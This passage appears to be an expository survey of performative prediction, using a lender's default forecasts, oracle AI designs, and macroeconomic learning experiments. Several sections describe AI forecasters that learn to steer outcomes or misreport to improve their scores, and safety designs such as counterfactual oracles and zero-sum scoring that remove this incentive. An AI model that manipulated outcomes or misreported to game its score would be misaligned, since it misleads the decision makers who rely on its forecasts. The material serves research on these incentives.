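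| Strictly proper rule | Lender's best-scoring forecast | True default rate there |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 0 | 0.05 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Exponential, rising | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Exponential, mirrored | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The two exponential rules give the same guarantee of accuracy, but one takes the lender to the bad equilibrium and the other to the good one. This happens because G is strictly convex for every strictly proper rule, so the best-scoring of several fixed points is always the lowest or the highest. The rule determines which, and a designer who looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

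The exponential rules are also impractical. With k = 123, the rule penalizes a small misreport about 800 million times as heavily when the true default rate is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a model trained on such a rule may forecast badly wherever the penalties are small. They prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the gap between the penalties grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

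For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero for all responses of a given sensitivity. Roughly, this is because a forecaster can misreport in a direction where mistakes are penalized only lightly, and so move the true probabilities in another direction that raises its score. With two outcomes there is only one direction, and the designer can penalize mistakes along it heavily.

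The errors can be large. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five outcomes under squared loss, with 948 randomly generated linear responses. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the fixed point. These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities, so overstating one probability by seven percentage points and understating another by seven gives a distance of about 0.1. A quarter of the forecasts were off by less than 0.042 and a quarter by more than 0.138. Real responses need not resemble random matrices, so these figures indicate that the effect is not negligible, but not how large it would be in practice. With two outcomes, the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models, has a worst-case bound less than half that of squared loss.

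Influence can do more harm where no fixed point exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. Exact retraining alternates between forecasts of 90 and 20 per cent, so these patients get extra care half the time. A forecaster that minimises its loss settles on exactly 70 per cent, which is just low enough for the hospital to withhold extra care, and 90 per cent of these patients die.

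A designer could put welfare into the score, for instance by deducting one point for every default. The rule would still be strictly proper, because the deduction depends only on the outcome. The deduction would change nothing for a learner with a stop-gradient, since it doesn't vary with p once the outcome is fixed. It would move the best forecast from 1 to about 0.01 for an influence-seeking learner facing the mirrored response. But the designer would then have to say how good or bad each outcome is, and Hudson regards avoiding that task as a main attraction of scoring for accuracy alone.

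### Which training methods reward influence

The two slopes correspond to familiar training methods, and it is easy to switch between them by accident.

When the lender updates on each loan by squared loss, it differentiates (p − y)² after y has been recorded as 0 or 1, so it treats y as a constant. The slope is 2(p − y), which averages to 2(p − f(p)). Ordinary supervised updates therefore have a built-in stop-gradient, whether the lender updates on one loan or a batch.

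Treutlein and Hudson contrast this with policy gradients, a reinforcement learning method. The lender would draw forecasts at random around its current one, publish them, and make the draws that scored well more likely. Each score includes the forecast's effect on borrowers, so the lender follows the full slope. The same happens if the lender keeps a table of the average score of every forecast it has tried and publishes the one with the best average.

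Regret has the same ambiguity. Treutlein and Hudson compare the learner with a rival forecaster that is given the true frequency in each round but cannot change it. Under mild conditions, average regret against this rival goes to zero exactly when the average forecast error does, although the forecasts may keep moving between fixed points. If the rival's forecasts are instead scored on the outcomes they would have caused, average regret goes to zero only if the learner approaches the performative optimum.

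A forecaster can also come to influence outcomes without any gradient through the outcome. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and show that an outer layer of selection can reveal it. In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the accurate prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness of the other at the next step, which raises the current loss and lowers later ones. Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often gave less accurate predictions that made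 later numbers easier to predict, even though each learner was still taking ordinary supervised steps. A bank that ran one forecaster per region and regularly copied the most accurate ones would apply the same kind of selection.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article raises interest in its topic and drives some users away. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and sped up the shifts in users' interests and in the mix of users. This speed-up appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that weak learners may pass a test that stronger ones would fail. Because the shifts were built into the simulation, the results show that selection can amplify them, but not how strong they are on real platforms.

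Their remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through copies of the environment so that a different learner inherits the changes each one makes. In the simple tests, learners then behaved much as they do under plain training, but the method did not work in the recommender simulation.

Hudson and Treutlein observe in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that historical records contain no case in which the model's own forecast affected the outcome. A forecaster that ignores its influence and one that exploits it can fit these records equally well and differ only after deployment, so training on the records alone does not determine which one results.

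### When the environment responds to the policy

In the examples so far, people respond to each forecast as the lender publishes it. Sometimes people respond instead to the rule behind the choices. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a company tests careful driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days, so they behave normally, and careful driving looks good. But if the cars drive carefully every day, other drivers learn this and cut them off.

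Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates are accurate in the limit, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best available given the environment's response to this policy. Ratifiability is the counterpart of a fixed point because both are defined by comparing alternatives while holding the environment's response constant.

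Bell and colleagues' central case is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A player can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that contains a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the opaque box if it expects the player to leave the transparent one. Let x be the policy's probability of taking only the opaque box. In their version, that action pays 10x on average and taking both boxes pays 10x + 5. Taking both boxes always pays 5 more, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both, and it earns 5. The policy's average payoff is 5 + 5x, so always taking only the opaque box would earn 10. Better luck or a better starting point could not help the learner here, because the best policy is not an equilibrium.

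In other environments the learner faces a choice like the lender's. Bell and colleagues describe a game against an opponent who follows the same policy as the learner. Both get 2 if they choose *a*, both get 1 if they choose *b*, and neither gets anything if their choices differ. Three policies are ratifiable, and the theorem allows all of them: always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* with probability 1/3. They also prove that in another environment, a common type of learner almost surely never settles on a policy, even though a ratifiable one exists.

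These results are compatible with Treutlein and Hudson's claim that a table of scores leads to the performative optimum, because the environment responds to different things in the two cases. Borrowers react to the forecast the lender publishes, so publishing 0.3 once is enough for the lender to learn what that forecast does. The prediction about a player's choice of boxes responds to the player's policy. If a player who nearly always takes both boxes takes one for a change, the prediction hardly changes and the box is probably empty. Single experiments therefore reveal the influence of an action but not of a policy. The usual policy gradient would also miss the policy's influence, since it weights sampled actions by their rewards and omits the policy's effect on those rewards. Bell and colleagues leave policy gradient methods to later work.

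One response is to evaluate whole policies directly. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) does this on small Newcomb-like problems, using an agent that maximizes the lowest expected reward its uncertainty allows.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to score an oracle (an AI system that only answers questions) without rewarding it for influencing the outcome. With some small probability, a mechanism hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer automatically. In all other rounds, people read the answer and the oracle's reward is zero whatever happens. The oracle then does best by reporting what would happen if nobody read its answer. In the causal analysis of *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal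 Influence Diagrams* (2019), the world in which people read the answer no longer affects the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by steering it.

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been without one, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero in rounds where the forecasts were hidden, but not in rounds where they were published. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8. The only self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5.

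With this method, the result in the lender example no longer depends on the starting forecast. Suppose 20 per cent of borrowers default when the lender sets its terms without seeing a forecast. The forecaster reports 0.2 whatever its starting forecast, and 18 per cent default once the lender sees that report. The result still depends on conditions in the rounds when the forecast is hidden. If those rounds fall in a panic in which 60 per cent default, the forecaster reports 0.6, and publishing that forecast raises the default rate to 64 per cent.

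If the lender hides one forecast in a hundred, it also learns from only 1 per cent of its rounds, and it has to act without a forecast in those rounds. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids both problems by hiding forecasts only inside the system's planning model, but the answers then depend on that model being right about a world the system may never observe.

The method can also fail when there are several forecasters. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn against asking a second oracle a hidden question, because the first may predict the second's answer and forecast its effects. Rubi and Johannes extend the point to two companies whose oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle ignores its own influence, but its forecast accounts for people reading the other's. The only mutually consistent pairs of forecasts may then be the self-fulfilling ones the method was meant to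 exclude.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson keeps the forecasts public and changes the forecasters' incentives. The decision maker asks for a separate forecast for each action it might take, so each question already includes the effect of its choice. With only one forecaster, this creates a new incentive to misreport. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm (2010), one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the first action and the forecaster's average logarithmic score is −0.69. If the forecaster claims that the first action succeeds only a fifth of the time, the decision maker takes the second, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the forecaster's average score rises to −0.56.

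With two forecasters, Hudson gives each one its own score minus the other's. If both are honest, both get zero whichever action the decision maker takes, so neither gains by steering it towards an action with a predictable outcome. If one misleads the decision maker about the chosen action, the other can raise its score by telling the truth. Hudson proves that the decision maker then takes its preferred action in every equilibrium, if it judges each action by the more favourable of its two forecasts. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this.

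In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained some models with the full gradient, including the part that passes through their effect on the decision. These models became more accurate about the actions they steered the decision maker towards but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. In models that had already learned to steer, zero-sum scoring between two slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster than cutting the gradient through the decision did.

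The lender could use this method to compare easy and tight credit directly, which retraining at 0.9 never does. The method would work only if forecasts affected borrowers solely through the lender's terms. If borrowers also read the forecasts and panicked, asking for a separate forecast under each set of terms would not remove that influence. The theorem also assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities for every action. Two forecasters trained on the records of a lender stuck at 0.9 might predict the same wrong default rate under easy credit, and neither would be penalized until the lender tried easy credit.

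## How learning with shrinking steps settles on an equilibrium

A lender can update its forecast p after every loan without measuring the default rate f(p). It moves the forecast to p + η(Y − p), where Y is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. If the gain η shrinks as records accumulate, where the forecast settles depends on the slope of f at each fixed point, the starting forecast and the chance outcomes of the early loans.

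### The path that remains when the noise averages out

Suppose the forecast is the share of defaults among all loans on record. After n loans, the next one gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), the same as every loan before it. The outcome Y equals f(p) on average, so the average step is η(f(p) − p).

When the gain is small, many loans pass before the forecast moves far. Over that stretch the random parts of the steps mostly cancel, while the average parts add up. Let τ be the sum of all the gains so far, used as a measure of time. The forecast then stays close to a solution of

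dp/dτ = f(p) − p.

These are the mean dynamics. For the lender, the right-hand side is −1.4(p − 0.1)(p − 0.4)(p − 0.9), so 0.4 again separates the basins of attraction of 0.1 and 0.9.

The gains must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, or the forecast could come to rest before it reached a fixed point. They must also shrink quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite, because that sum limits the total variance of the noise still to come. Gains of 1/n meet both conditions.

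Shrinking steps also make learning slow, because τ grows only with the logarithm of the number of loans. Exact retraining takes a forecast from 0.30 to 0.15 in eight rounds. The mean dynamics cover the same distance in about eight units of τ, which requires the lender's records to grow more than 3,000-fold. A lender that starts with ten loans on record would need over 30,000 more.

Near a fixed point where f has slope s, a small error e changes at the rate (s − 1)e, so it shrinks if s is below 1. A step of fixed size η multiplies the error by 1 − η(1 − s), so the error shrinks if s is below 1 and η(1 − s) is below 2. When η = 1, the slope must be between −1 and 1, which is the condition Treutlein and Hudson give for exact retraining. Any slope below 1 works if η is small enough.

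The two conditions differ only for self-defeating feedback. When the true frequency is 1 − p, retraining can cycle forever, whereas dp/dτ = 1 − 2p converges to 0.5 from any start because small steps prevent overshooting. Retraining does not overshoot in the lender's case, so smaller steps leave its bad fixed point stable.

### The same condition in macroeconomics

Macroeconomists derived this condition decades before performative prediction, for people whose price forecasts help set prices. Evans and McGough (2020), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, explain it with a market in which firms choose their output before they know the price. If firms expect a high price, they produce more, and the price falls. The firms don't know how costs affect the price, so they re-estimate the relationship each period by least squares. Least squares weights all past periods equally, so after n periods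 the newest one gets a weight of 1/n.

The relationship that the firms estimate is their perceived law of motion. When they act on it, prices follow a possibly different relationship, the actual law of motion. Write θ for the estimated coefficients and T(θ) for the coefficients that result when everyone acts on θ. An equilibrium is a fixed point of T, and economists call it *expectationally stable* if the equation

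dθ/dτ = T(θ) − θ

leads back to it after a small disturbance. The lender's response function f is the same kind of map for a single number. In this market T is linear with a single slope, and Bray and Savin, followed by Marcet and Sargent, proved in the 1980s that least-squares learning converges with probability 1 if the slope is below 1 and with probability 0 if it is above 1. For several linked coefficients, the slopes become the eigenvalues of T's matrix of derivatives, whose real parts must all be below 1.

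That market has only one equilibrium. When there are several, Evans and McGough note that guaranteeing convergence to a particular one usually requires a *projection facility*, a rule that returns the estimates to a chosen region whenever they leave it. The choice of region can determine the equilibrium in advance, as a cap on the lender's forecasts can. Without such a rule, the theorems give weaker results, such as a positive probability of converging to a given stable equilibrium.

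### What noise rules out and what it leaves to chance

Under the mean dynamics, a forecast of exactly 0.4 would stay there, but noise moves it away. Robin Pemantle proved in 1990, for a broad class of urn models and learning rules with shrinking steps, that the process has probability zero of converging to an unstable point if the noise keeps pushing it in the unstable direction. When the forecast is 0.4, each loan's outcome has a standard deviation of 0.49, so the lender's learning process meets this condition.

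The average step makes the forecast's distance from 0.4 grow in proportion to n^0.21, where 0.21 is the amount by which the slope exceeds 1. The distance divided by n^0.21 approaches a random number that depends on the whole sequence of outcomes. The forecast could converge to 0.4 only if that number were exactly zero, which has probability zero because the number is continuously distributed.

The forecast can still stay near 0.4 for a long time, because doubling its distance from 0.4 takes about 27 times as many loans as the lender already has on record. A lender with a long history near 0.4 might see no movement for years and conclude that the forecast had reached a stable equilibrium.

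Noise does not rule out a bad fixed point that is stable. The default rate is never zero, so from any starting forecast, a run of defaults long enough to carry the lender into the upper basin is always possible. The lender may then stay there, because noise moves the forecast less as the records grow. Learning therefore has a positive probability of settling on 0.1 and a positive probability of settling on 0.9, wherever it starts.

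Early loans can move the forecast a lot if the lender's starting forecast carries little weight. The lender's record can be modeled as an urn with one red ball for each default and one white ball for each repayment. The forecast p is the share of red balls, and each new loan adds a red ball with probability f(p) and a white ball otherwise. A lender that starts at 0.4 with a weight of 10 has 4 red balls and 6 white. Five repayments in a row lower its forecast to 4/15, or 0.27. With a weight of 1,000, the same five repayments lower it only to 400/1,005, or 0.398.

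| Starting weight at 0.4 | Forecast after five repayments | Approximate chance of still ending at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.38 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.398 | 44% |

The last column uses a normal approximation, which is crude for the smallest urn. Before the five repayments, the chance was about one half in every row. With a weight of 10, the lender has about a one in seven chance of starting with five repayments, and if it does, they largely determine which equilibrium it settles on.

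A larger starting weight also makes the lender's initial forecast harder to change, whether that forecast is good or bad. If the lender begins with 2 defaults among 10 loans, 4 more defaults in a row would take the forecast above 0.4. If it begins with 200 defaults among 1,000 loans, it would take 334. A lender that begins with 900 defaults among 1,000 loans would need 1,251 consecutive repayments to leave the bad basin, while only about one borrower in ten repays. A subsidy that could move a new lender out of the bad basin would therefore have almost no effect on an old one.

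In the 1980s, the economist Brian Arthur used urns like this to describe competition between technologies with increasing returns, meaning that each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Small accidents in early adoption can then decide which technology takes over the market, an outcome Arthur called lock-in, and the winner may be the worse of the two.

### Two inflation rates for one deficit

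f(p) − p does not measure welfare, so there is no general reason for stable equilibria to be better ones. But the stable equilibrium is better in the case economists have studied most closely, in which a government pays for part of its spending by printing money and either of two constant inflation rates would raise the revenue it needs.

The version in Adam, Evans and Honkapohja (2004), in *Are Stationary Hyperinflation Paths Learnable?*, makes the demand for money fall in a straight line as expected inflation rises. Let x be the factor by which people expect prices to rise each period, so that x = 1.5 means 50 per cent inflation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people want to hold money worth 3 − x units of goods and that the government prints enough to buy 0.5 units. If everyone expects the factor x in every period, prices actually rise by the factor

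T(x) = (3 − x)/(2.5 − x).

T(x) equals x at 1.5 and at 2. At 50 per cent inflation people hold 1.5 units of money and lose a third of its value, and at 100 per cent they hold 1 unit and lose half, so the government collects 0.5 either way. The slope of T is 0.5/(2.5 − x)², which is 0.5 at the low rate and 2 at the high one. Learning therefore returns to 50 per cent inflation after a small disturbance and moves away from 100 per cent.

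The high inflation rate is bad and unstable for the same reason. Beyond some point, more inflation brings in less revenue, because people cut their holdings of money faster than the government can tax them. If demand for money falls as expected inflation rises, the slope of T at a steady state exceeds 1 exactly when that steady state lies beyond this point. A rise in expected inflation then shrinks money holdings so much that the government has to print money even faster than people expected. The lender's bad fixed point is stable, because when nine in ten borrowers default, a small rise in the forecast produces a smaller rise in defaults.

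If expectations rise past an unstable bad equilibrium, learning can also lead to something worse. When people expect inflation above 100 per cent, actual inflation exceeds what they expect, so their expectations keep rising. Once they expect 150 per cent, they want to hold only 0.5 units of money, no more than the government needs to collect, so no finite price clears the market.

A limit on the deficit can turn this collapse into a third equilibrium. Evans, Honkapohja and Marimon (2001), in *Convergence in Monetary Inflation Models with Heterogeneous Learning Rules*, study governments whose deficits may not exceed a given fraction of market activity. They find that learning sometimes ends in a high-inflation state in which the limit binds, but that a tight enough limit makes learning converge to the low rate from any starting point. The invented numbers give the same results if money holdings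 stand in for market activity. A limit of 60 per cent creates a stable steady state at 150 per cent inflation, so the economy has a good equilibrium, a bad one and an unstable one between them, as in the lender example. A limit of 40 per cent leaves only the equilibrium at 50 per cent inflation.

Evans and McGough describe a similar danger when inflation is very low. If a central bank sets interest rates by a standard rule but cannot cut them below zero, the economy has an unintended steady state with very low inflation or deflation, as well as the one the bank aims for. The unintended state is unstable under learning, but if people become pessimistic enough, the economy moves past it into a region where output and inflation keep falling. In a later model, the economy can get stuck in lasting stagnation at a third steady state, and a large fiscal stimulus may be needed to avoid this.

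The outcome also depends on the forecasting model that learners use. So far they have expected a constant rate of inflation. Adam and colleagues instead let them estimate how inflation in one period depends on inflation in the period before. In the numerical example, there are then equilibria in which inflation fluctuates around 100 per cent and three quarters of any deviation carries over to the next period. Adam and colleagues prove that learners can converge to such equilibria if they see current inflation when they make their forecasts. If enough of them have only last period's figures, these equilibria become unstable. A more flexible forecasting model and more recent data, which would normally be improvements, can thus allow learners to reach a bad equilibrium.

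### Inflation in the laboratory

Learning and perfect foresight give opposite predictions here. If people foresaw every future price correctly, inflation that began at 60 per cent in the numerical example would climb towards 100 per cent. Marimon and Sunder (1993), in *Indeterminacy of Equilibria in a Hyperinflationary World*, tested which prediction holds for paid human subjects.

*Monetary Theory in the Laboratory* (Duffy, 1998) describes the design. In each period, some subjects were "young" and others "old". The young received more chips than the old, and each subject's earnings depended on the product of the chips held in youth and in old age, so the young wanted to save. They could save only by selling chips for francs, which had no value of their own. Each young subject stated how many chips they would sell at each possible price, and the experimenter announced the price at which supply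 met demand. The experimenter also acted as the government, printing enough francs each period to buy a fixed number of chips per head, and the subjects knew this. Subjects sitting out a period forecast inflation.

Experimenters have to hide when an experiment of this kind will end, because nobody should accept francs just before a known final period. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, Lim, Prescott and Sunder stopped without warning and converted the remaining francs into chips at the average price that the idle subjects had forecast.

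In every session, inflation stayed near the low steady state and never settled at the high one or exploded. Marimon and Sunder tried to explain the paths with simple learning rules. According to Duffy, no single rule fitted all the sessions, but one that moves expected inflation part of the way towards the latest actual rate fitted many of them reasonably well. Under that rule too, the low rate is stable and the high one is not. In a later series, the subjects only made forecasts, and in a few sessions inflation kept cycling around the low rate instead of settling there.

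Hazlett and Kernen produced a collapse by using the later design but raising government purchases step by step for about ten periods and then holding them constant, always below the highest level the economy could sustain. Two of three sessions with inexperienced subjects ended in hyperinflation and the collapse of the currency. In one of them, inflation followed the low steady state until period 11, kept rising after purchases levelled off, reached 20,841 per cent in period 16 and destroyed the currency in period 17.

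The mean dynamics suggest why. A larger deficit raises the low steady state and lowers the high one, which is the edge of the good basin. In the numerical example, increasing the deficit from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the low rate from 5 to 50 per cent and cuts the high rate from 185 to 100 per cent, narrowing the gap from 180 percentage points to 50. Subjects who had watched inflation rise for ten periods had reason to expect further increases, and a modest overshoot in their expectations was enough to cross the edge.

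The subjects Hazlett and Kernen brought back for a second session always stayed close to the low rate. This is encouraging, but those subjects had two advantages that an economy still in its first hyperinflation lacks. They had already seen a whole episode, and the experimenter had restarted the economy for them.

In *Inflation Expectations and Stability in an Overlapping Generations Experiment with Money Creation*, students in Amsterdam forecast inflation over 50 periods, and coordination was also harder when the money supply grew faster. Together, these experiments support the slope condition as a guide to which steady states people reach. Only the collapses test the claim about starting points, and very few occurred.

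### Learning to believe in sunspots

Learners can also come to rely on a signal that has no connection with the economy. Economists call such a signal a sunspot. In a sunspot equilibrium, the signal matters only because people expect it to. Michael Woodford proved in 1990 that sunspot equilibria can be stable under learning in a simple monetary economy.

Evans and McGough give a linear example in which today's outcome is always −2 times what people expect tomorrow's to be. In one equilibrium, the outcome is always zero. Now suppose everyone watches a random signal whose average value tomorrow is −0.5 times its value today. If people believe that the outcome always equals the signal, then on a day when the signal is 1 they expect an outcome of −0.5 tomorrow, which makes today's outcome −2 × −0.5 = 1, as they believed.

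People who believed that the outcome was three times the signal would be right as well. If they estimate a constant a and a response c to the signal, the map T sends a to −2a and leaves c unchanged. The constant has a slope of −2, so learning drives it to zero. The response has a slope of exactly 1, so learning neither strengthens nor weakens it, and a response estimated from early data can persist. If outcomes fluctuate for no reason, people who dislike risk are worse off than if outcomes stayed at zero, but their forecasts give them no reason to change their beliefs.

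If the multiplier is 2 instead of −2, sunspot equilibria exist but are unstable under learning. Even with −2, they are unstable if people forecast from the previous outcome instead of the persistent signal, although the equilibria are the same. As with inflation, which equilibria are stable under learning depends partly on the form of the forecasting model.

In the laboratory, Marimon, Sunder and Spear (1992), in *Expectationally-Driven Market Volatility*, found cycles driven by expectations only after subjects had experienced a series of real shocks that produced a real cycle. Duffy adds that the sunspot signal had moved with those shocks and still seemed to influence expectations after they stopped. This fits a response with a slope of 1, because the signal predicted outcomes while the shocks lasted, and the subjects' own behaviour could keep it informative afterwards.

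### Cycles and chaos

A forecast may also never settle. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several forecasters, such as hedge funds, that predict the same outcome and push it in the opposite direction by acting on their predictions. Each uses a linear model with non-negative coefficients that add up to 1, and updates it by exponentiated gradient, which multiplies each coefficient by a factor that depends on the slope of the loss. Under the paper's conditions, there is only one stable set of models and it has the lowest total loss, so the forecasters have no bad equilibrium to avoid.

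With small enough steps, the forecasters converge to the equilibrium from every start in which all the coefficients are positive. But for any fixed step size, Piliouras and Yu prove that with two features and some further conditions, the forecasts become chaotic once the forecasters' combined influence is large enough. Chaotic here means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together again and again, but also keep separating. Either one very influential forecaster or many small ones can cause this.

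In the simulation, the first coefficient should settle at 0.7. Near that value, if all the forecasters start from the same model, one update multiplies the error by 1 − 4.2η(1 + Λ), where Λ is their combined influence. With η = 0.05 and Λ = 14, the factor is −2.15, so small errors change sign and more than double in each round. The simulated forecasts and their losses were chaotic, and the forecasts stayed chaotic when the forecasters estimated the slope of the loss from random samples. At the same step size, eight forecasters with an influence of 1 each would settle at 0.7, but nine would not.

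This is consistent with the theorem that least-squares learning converges no matter how strongly prices respond in the opposite direction to expectations. A gain of 1/n eventually falls below any fixed threshold, so the wild movements end. But the threshold falls as more forecasters join. If their number grew in proportion to the length of their records, η(1 + Λ) would not shrink to zero, and the wild movements might never end.

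Shrinking steps do not rule out cycles either when several forecasts interact. The mean dynamics of a single forecast move along a line and cannot return to a value they have left, but two forecasts can circle. Suppose two lenders have only one joint fixed point, where both forecast a default rate of 0.5. Near it, each lender's default rate rises by 1.2 points for every point its own forecast rises. When the first lender tightens credit, its risky borrowers move to the second, whose default rate rises by one point for every point the first lender's forecast rises. When the second tightens, its safe borrowers move to the first, whose default rate falls by the same amount. The matrix of these responses has eigenvalues 1.2 ± i, with real parts above 1, so the forecasts spiral away from 0.5. They must stay between 0 and 1 and have no other fixed point to settle at, so the mean dynamics end up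 in a loop. With gains of 1/n, each lap takes far longer than the last, because near the fixed point the lenders' records must grow about 535-fold to complete one.

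## How learning with constant steps leaves one equilibrium for another

Shrinking steps suit a lender that thinks its oldest loans are as informative as its newest. A lender that suspects borrowers have changed will keep the gain constant, so that old outcomes gradually lose weight. Its forecast then keeps moving between 0.1 and 0.9, and the escape costs of the two basins determine how long it stays near each.

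### Why the forecast keeps moving

With a constant gain of 0.01, a loan's weight shrinks by 1 per cent each time a new loan arrives. The latest 69 loans carry half the total weight, however many loans the lender has on record. The mean dynamics are the same as with shrinking gains, but the noise persists because the steps don't shrink.

Near a fixed point where f has slope s, each loan adds noise and the mean dynamics pull the forecast back. The two balance when the variance of the forecast is about

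ηf(p)(1 − f(p)) / (2(1 − s)).

At a gain of 0.01, this gives a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points around the good forecast of 0.1 and 2.8 points around the bad forecast of 0.9. A smaller gain makes these fluctuations smaller but does not eliminate them.

A constant gain also keeps a forecast from becoming harder to change as the history grows. With equal weights, a lender that had seen 900 defaults in 1,000 loans needed 1,251 consecutive repayments to leave the bad basin. With a constant gain of 0.01, it needs 81, however many loans it has already made.

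This behaviour appears in a model with several possible inflation rates that George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja published in 1993. According to *Escaping Nash Inflation* (Cho, Williams and Sargent, 2002), inflation in the model converged to one of the stable equilibria when people weighted all past data equally, but moved back and forth among them when people used a fixed gain.

### The least unlikely way out

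The theory of large deviations deals with the probabilities of rare events such as these escapes. Its main idea is that when a rare event happens, it almost always happens in the least unlikely way.

Suppose the lender's forecast is 0.1 and its gain is 0.01. A run of 41 defaults would raise the forecast above 0.4, but the chance that the next 41 loans all default is less than one in 10²⁶. The forecast is far more likely to get there through a long spell in which defaults run slightly above their true rate.

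To find the best such spell, suppose the forecast p is a little above 0.1 and defaults occur for a while at a rate r instead of f(p).

1. For m loans, the probability of this is roughly exp(−m(r − f(p))² / (2f(p)(1 − f(p)))).
2. The forecast rises by about η(r − p) per loan, so raising it by a small amount dp takes dp/(η(r − p)) loans.
3. A high r makes each loan's outcome less likely, while an r barely above p requires a great many loans. The total improbability is smallest when r is as far above p as f(p) is below it.
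4. With that r, raising the forecast by dp multiplies the probability by exp(−c dp/η), where c = 2(p − f(p)) / (f(p)(1 − f(p))).

When the forecast is 0.2, for example, the true default rate is 0.18, and on the least unlikely path borrowers default at a rate of 0.22. Adding up the cost from the stable point to the edge of its basin at 0.4 gives the escape cost,

V = ∫ 2|f(p) − p| / (f(p)(1 − f(p))) dp.

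The expected wait for an escape grows like exp(V/η) as the gain shrinks.

Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed this theory for random processes in continuous time, and Paul Dupuis and Harold Kushner extended it to learning rules like the lender's. Williams (2018), in *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models*, made it practical for learners who re-estimate linear models with several coefficients. Their estimates can escape in many directions, so V becomes the lowest action, a measure of how unlikely a path is, over all paths out of a chosen region. If the shocks are bounded, as the lender's yes-or-no outcomes are, the gain times the logarithm of the expected wait tends to V. If they are unbounded, Williams's theorem gives only an upper bound on the probability of escape.

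When the gain is small, the remaining wait also hardly depends on how long the forecast has already stayed near the equilibrium. Nearly every failed escape ends with the forecast back at its fixed point, and the next attempt starts from there. A lender that has stayed near 0.9 for ten years is no more likely to leave soon than one that arrived last month.

### The lender's two escape costs

The integral gives an escape barrier of about 0.050 from the good forecast and 0.178 from the bad one. The bad forecast is harder to leave because the forecast has to move 0.5 instead of 0.3 and the pull back is stronger. The gap between the forecast and the true default rate reaches five percentage points between 0.4 and 0.9, compared with two between 0.1 and 0.4.

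Because the gain divides the cost inside an exponential, this moderate difference has enormous effects.

| Gain | exp(V/η) from 0.1 | exp(V/η) from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12 | 7,000 |
| 0.01 | 150 | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 0.005 | 23,000 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

The average waiting time is each factor times a multiplier that depends on the slopes of f and the size of the noise, and that changes much more slowly with the gain than the factor does. With the multiplier included, a lender with a gain of 0.01 that makes 1,000 loans a day would leave the good forecast after a year or two on average, and the bad one after more than 100,000 years. It would spend over 99.99 per cent of its time near the bad forecast.

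The integral relies on a diffusion approximation, which treats the noise as normally distributed. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives slightly lower values, 0.048 and 0.166, and the same ranking.

As the gain shrinks towards zero, the share of time near 0.9 approaches 1, so the bad equilibrium is the stochastically stable one. The same kind of comparison selects equilibria in finite populations whose members occasionally make mistakes. But with a smaller gain, the long-run shares also take longer to emerge. At a gain of 0.005, a lender that starts at the good forecast would stay there for centuries, and its starting point would matter far more to its borrowers than the long-run shares. With a larger gain, a lender leaves the bad forecast sooner but still returns to it. At a gain of 0.05, it leaves 0.9 after only roughly 20,000 loans, yet it still spends about nine tenths of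 its time in the bad basin.

The formula for V depends only on the gap between the forecast and the true default rate and on the variance of the outcomes, not on how borrowers fare. With the mirrored response function 1 − f(1 − p), the two values of V swap, becoming 0.178 for leaving 0.1 and 0.050 for leaving 0.9, so the lender would spend nearly all its time at the good forecast. Borrowers prefer 0.1 in both cases. Averaging over more loans would not help them either. With the original response function, updating on batches of ten loans with the same gain per batch would make both values ten times as high, and the lender would spend even more of its time at the bad forecast.

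### A government that keeps escaping high inflation

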